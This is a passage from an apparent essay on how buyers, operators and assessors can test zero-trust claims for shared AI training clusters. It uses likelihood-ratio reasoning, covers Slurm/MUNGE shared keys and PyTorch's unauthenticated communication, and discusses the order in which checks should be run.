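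| Finding | Chance if zero trust | Chance if relabelled | Ratio | Odds afterwards | Probability of zero trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | – | – | – | 0.25 to 1 | 20% |
| Certificate | 88% | 80% | 1.1 | 0.275 to 1 | 22% |
| Observed refusals | 90% | 15% | 6 | 1.65 to 1 | 62% |
| Cluster A: a search finds no master key | 95% | 40% | 2.4 | 3.9 to 1 | 80% |
| Cluster B: the search finds a master key | 5% | 60% | 1/12 | 0.14 to 1 | 12% |

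A cluster that refuses the connections has a 60% chance of being zero trust, and the certificate adds the other two percentage points. Out of 100 clusters, 20 would be zero trust, and 18 of those would refuse. Of the 80 relabelled perimeters, 12 would refuse too, so 18 of the 30 clusters that refuse would be zero trust. Concluding that the chance is 85% because only 15% of relabelled perimeters would refuse is a mistake that Fenton and Neil describe as the prosecutor's fallacy.

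The master key leaves cluster B at 12%, lower than before the buyer saw any evidence. This is reasonable because an intruder with the key may be able to remove the rule that refused the test connection. If B's operator had claimed that no single credential opens every host, the master key would disprove the claim, and the buyer wouldn't need to calculate anything.

The result depends heavily on the assumptions. Giving the refusals a ratio of 3 instead of 6 would reduce the 62% to 45%, while a ratio of 10 would raise it to 73%. Lund and Iyer (2016) argue in *Likelihood Ratio as Weight of Forensic Evidence* that no single number can be an objective or definitive weight of evidence, because different assumptions can fit the available information and lead to different conclusions.

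Heuer also suggests considering how easily someone could fake each finding. Suppose half of the relabelled perimeters that would fail the refusal test could pass it by preparing two hosts in advance. The share that pass would rise from 15% to 57.5%, the likelihood ratio would fall to about 1.6, and the buyer would end up only 30% confident that the design was built for break-ins. Letting the tester choose the hosts is therefore more useful than making many extra attempts on hosts the operator chose.

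### The master key in an ordinary scheduler

Some master keys are part of a cluster's normal software. The scheduler Slurm commonly uses MUNGE to confirm which user sent a request. MUNGE requires all hosts in the cluster to share one cryptographic key, according to Slurm's *Authentication Plugins*.

In February 2026, MUNGE's developers announced a flaw that could leak key material to an attacker with local access. OSG (2026) warned that an attacker who obtained this material could impersonate any user, including root, to services that rely on MUNGE. If a storage gateway accepts Slurm's information about who owns a job without verifying it, the attacker could reach every project's checkpoints even when the gateway is working as designed.

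It's more useful to ask how many tenants a stolen Slurm key could affect than whether the key is shared. A theft affects one tenant if each has its own Slurm installation and key, but it may affect all forty if forty tenants share an installation. An assessor who counted every shared key as a master key would fail nearly every Slurm cluster, including carefully designed ones, so the finding would have a ratio close to 1 and would barely help separate good designs from bad ones.

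The assessor should also ask how quickly the operator can replace the key. Wickberg (2026), in *MUNGE security issue (CVE-2026-25506)*, told administrators that they could not safely replace it while a cluster was running. He advised against replacing it if they installed the fix promptly, whereas OSG recommended replacing it as a precaution. One administrator in the discussion planned to wait for the next scheduled maintenance. Slurm's own alternative to MUNGE has supported several keys with expiry dates since version 24.05, so an operator can replace one without restarting the whole cluster at once. Hosts still share keys, but an operator that expects break-ins has a good reason to prefer this alternative.

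### Why related findings must not be multiplied

After the certificate and one set of refusals, the buyer's estimate is 62%. Suppose the tester then repeats the refusals on a different pair of hosts. If the same partition setting blocked both connections, the second result was nearly certain after the first, whichever kind of cluster it was. Its likelihood ratio is close to 1, so the buyer should stay near 62% rather than multiply the odds by 6 again and reach 91%.

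Multiplying likelihood ratios works only if the findings are independent of each other within each kind of cluster. In an example from Fenton and Neil, a DNA match has a ratio of 100 and an eyewitness identification has a ratio of 5, which multiply to 500. If the witness already knew about the match, the identification is weaker evidence, and the combined ratio falls to 300.

A SOC 2 auditor may have tested the multi-factor login, so a buyer who counts both the audit and the login as evidence is partly counting the login twice. Separate controls can also be related, because an operator careful enough to protect its network probably protected its storage too. After a network refusal, the ratio for a storage refusal might therefore be 2 or 3 instead of 6.

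A simple precaution is to group findings by the control that produced them and count each group once. Ten blocked connections, one storage refusal and one timed withdrawal of access make three groups. A buyer can do this, and look for controls with no findings, without estimating ratios.

### Which checks to do first

It makes sense to start with quick checks that could disprove the claim. The times below are rough estimates and assume the cluster's operator cooperates.

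| Order | Customer | Operator | Outside assessor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | From a job, try to list other tenants' machines, jobs and measurements (under an hour) | List the known keys and tokens and count the hosts each one opens (a day) | Pick twenty staff entries from the log and request the approvals (a few hours) |
| 2 | Use one of its own projects to request another's file (an hour or two) | Have a job request a fake checkpoint from another project (a day) | Watch the operator search for shared credentials, then check some hosts directly (a day) |
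| 3 | Withdraw a running job's permission and time the refusal (half a day) | Withdraw access from a test job and replace a shared key (several days) | Attempt connections between two tenant accounts and find them in the log (several days) |
| 4 | Rent a second account on the same backend and try to connect to it (several days) | Hire testers to start from inside (weeks) | Run a full test from several footholds (weeks) |

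A customer should get the provider's permission before trying to cross any boundary. The second account is last on the list mainly because the provider has to place it on the same network. The computing may be cheap, since one node with eight GPUs costs $384 a day at $2 per GPU-hour.

The operator should start with credentials because only it can search everywhere for them, and because one bad key can undo the other controls. The assessor can start with staff access, which customers can hardly check.

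If the environment fails an early check, the buyer should confirm the result and show it to the operator, since the tester may have misread it. If the result stands, the buyer can reject the zero-trust claim without paying for weeks of attack testing. An operator that wants to fix its cluster should still run the remaining tests to find any other faults.

### Is a yes-or-no verdict misleading?

Zero trust is a matter of degree. CISA's model has four stages, and NIST expects most organisations to combine zero trust with perimeter defences for a long time. Sorting every cluster into "real" or "relabelled" is therefore unfair to an operator that has done part of the work.

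This objection is correct, and it affects the calculation too. Fenton and Neil stress that a likelihood ratio is a valid measure only if the two hypotheses exclude each other and cover every possibility. Many clusters fit neither description. For example, an operator may separate its tenants strictly but let all the jobs of one tenant read each other's files.

Suppose that out of 100 clusters, 20 are zero trust throughout, 30 separate only tenants, and 50 are relabelled perimeters. In each cluster, a tester tries to connect from one tenant's node to another tenant's node. The first two kinds refuse the connection 90% of the time and the relabelled perimeters 15% of the time, so the expected numbers of refusals are 18, 27 and 7.5. A cluster that refuses has only a 34% chance of being zero trust throughout, largely because clusters that separate only tenants refuse just as often. The buyer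 needs the storage test between two projects of the same tenant to tell those two kinds apart.

It is better to judge each boundary separately. For example, "No job can read another project's checkpoints" is either true or false of a given cluster on a given day. The boundaries between tenants and around staff access might hold while the one between a single tenant's jobs does not. If a rule is in force on 990 of 1,000 hosts, the operator should report that number and identify the other ten.

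An overall rating of "largely zero trust" wouldn't tell a laboratory whether to put a second project on the cluster, but these answers would.

### Does strict checking inside a training job cost too much?

Another objection is that checks between the nodes of one training job may slow it too much to justify the protection they add. The software that runs these jobs is already largely built on that assumption. PyTorch, a widely used program for training AI models, has no authorisation or encryption for communication between machines, which its developers attribute to performance. It accepts connections from anywhere and runs the work it receives, so anyone who can reach it over the network can run code as the job's user. The guide for vLLM, which serves finished models, repeats the warning that PyTorch's communication features aren't built for untrusted networks.

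Newer network designs also treat the job as a natural group. *Ultra Ethernet's Design Principles and Architectural Innovations* (2025) describes an optional security layer for AI networks that uses a "zero trust" model. The switches are untrusted, but all members of a "secure domain" share one key, so anyone who steals it from one member can pose as the others. *Stateless Encryption Profile for Enhanced Encapsulating Security Payload (EESP)* (Xia, Jiang and Yue, 2026), a draft internet standard, explains that shared keys are appealing because storing separate encryption keys for a very large number of connections strains the memory of network hardware. Giving every pair of 4,608 accelerators its own key would require about 10.6 million keys. The draft also tells operators to consider how much a stolen root key would expose.

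A shared key is often a sensible compromise within one job. The job's nodes work on the same model, and in many training methods each node holds or receives all the weights at some point, so an intruder on one node may already have what the extra checks would protect. If those checks slowed the job by 5%, a 30-day run on 4,608 GPUs at $2 per GPU-hour would cost about $330,000 more. Most operators would probably benefit more from spending that money on separate storage credentials for each job.

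Practitioners who work with shared clusters put the important boundaries further out. Martin considers it very difficult to strictly separate tenants within one Kubernetes cluster, partly because Kubernetes doesn't divide machines between projects the way it divides other resources. An intruder who breaks out of a less sensitive project can probably move to another node. He relies most on separate cloud accounts, which an operator can tear down and rebuild completely, and adds other layers because none is sufficient alone. Nanos and colleagues also object to tenants sharing a Kubernetes control plane, including its scheduler and database.

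The cost objection therefore justifies trust between the nodes of one job, but not trust across the job's boundary. The Ultra Ethernet design allows several jobs to share a secure domain, so a buyer should ask whether the operator gives each job its own. The buyer should also ask how quickly the operator can remove a compromised node and give the remaining ones a new key.

PyTorch's openness also makes the outer boundary more important, because an intruder who crosses it may not need a password or a software flaw to take over the job. A tester can check the boundary by starting a distributed PyTorch job in one test project and trying to connect to its communication port from another project. That connection should fail, but the same attempt from one of the job's own nodes should succeed.
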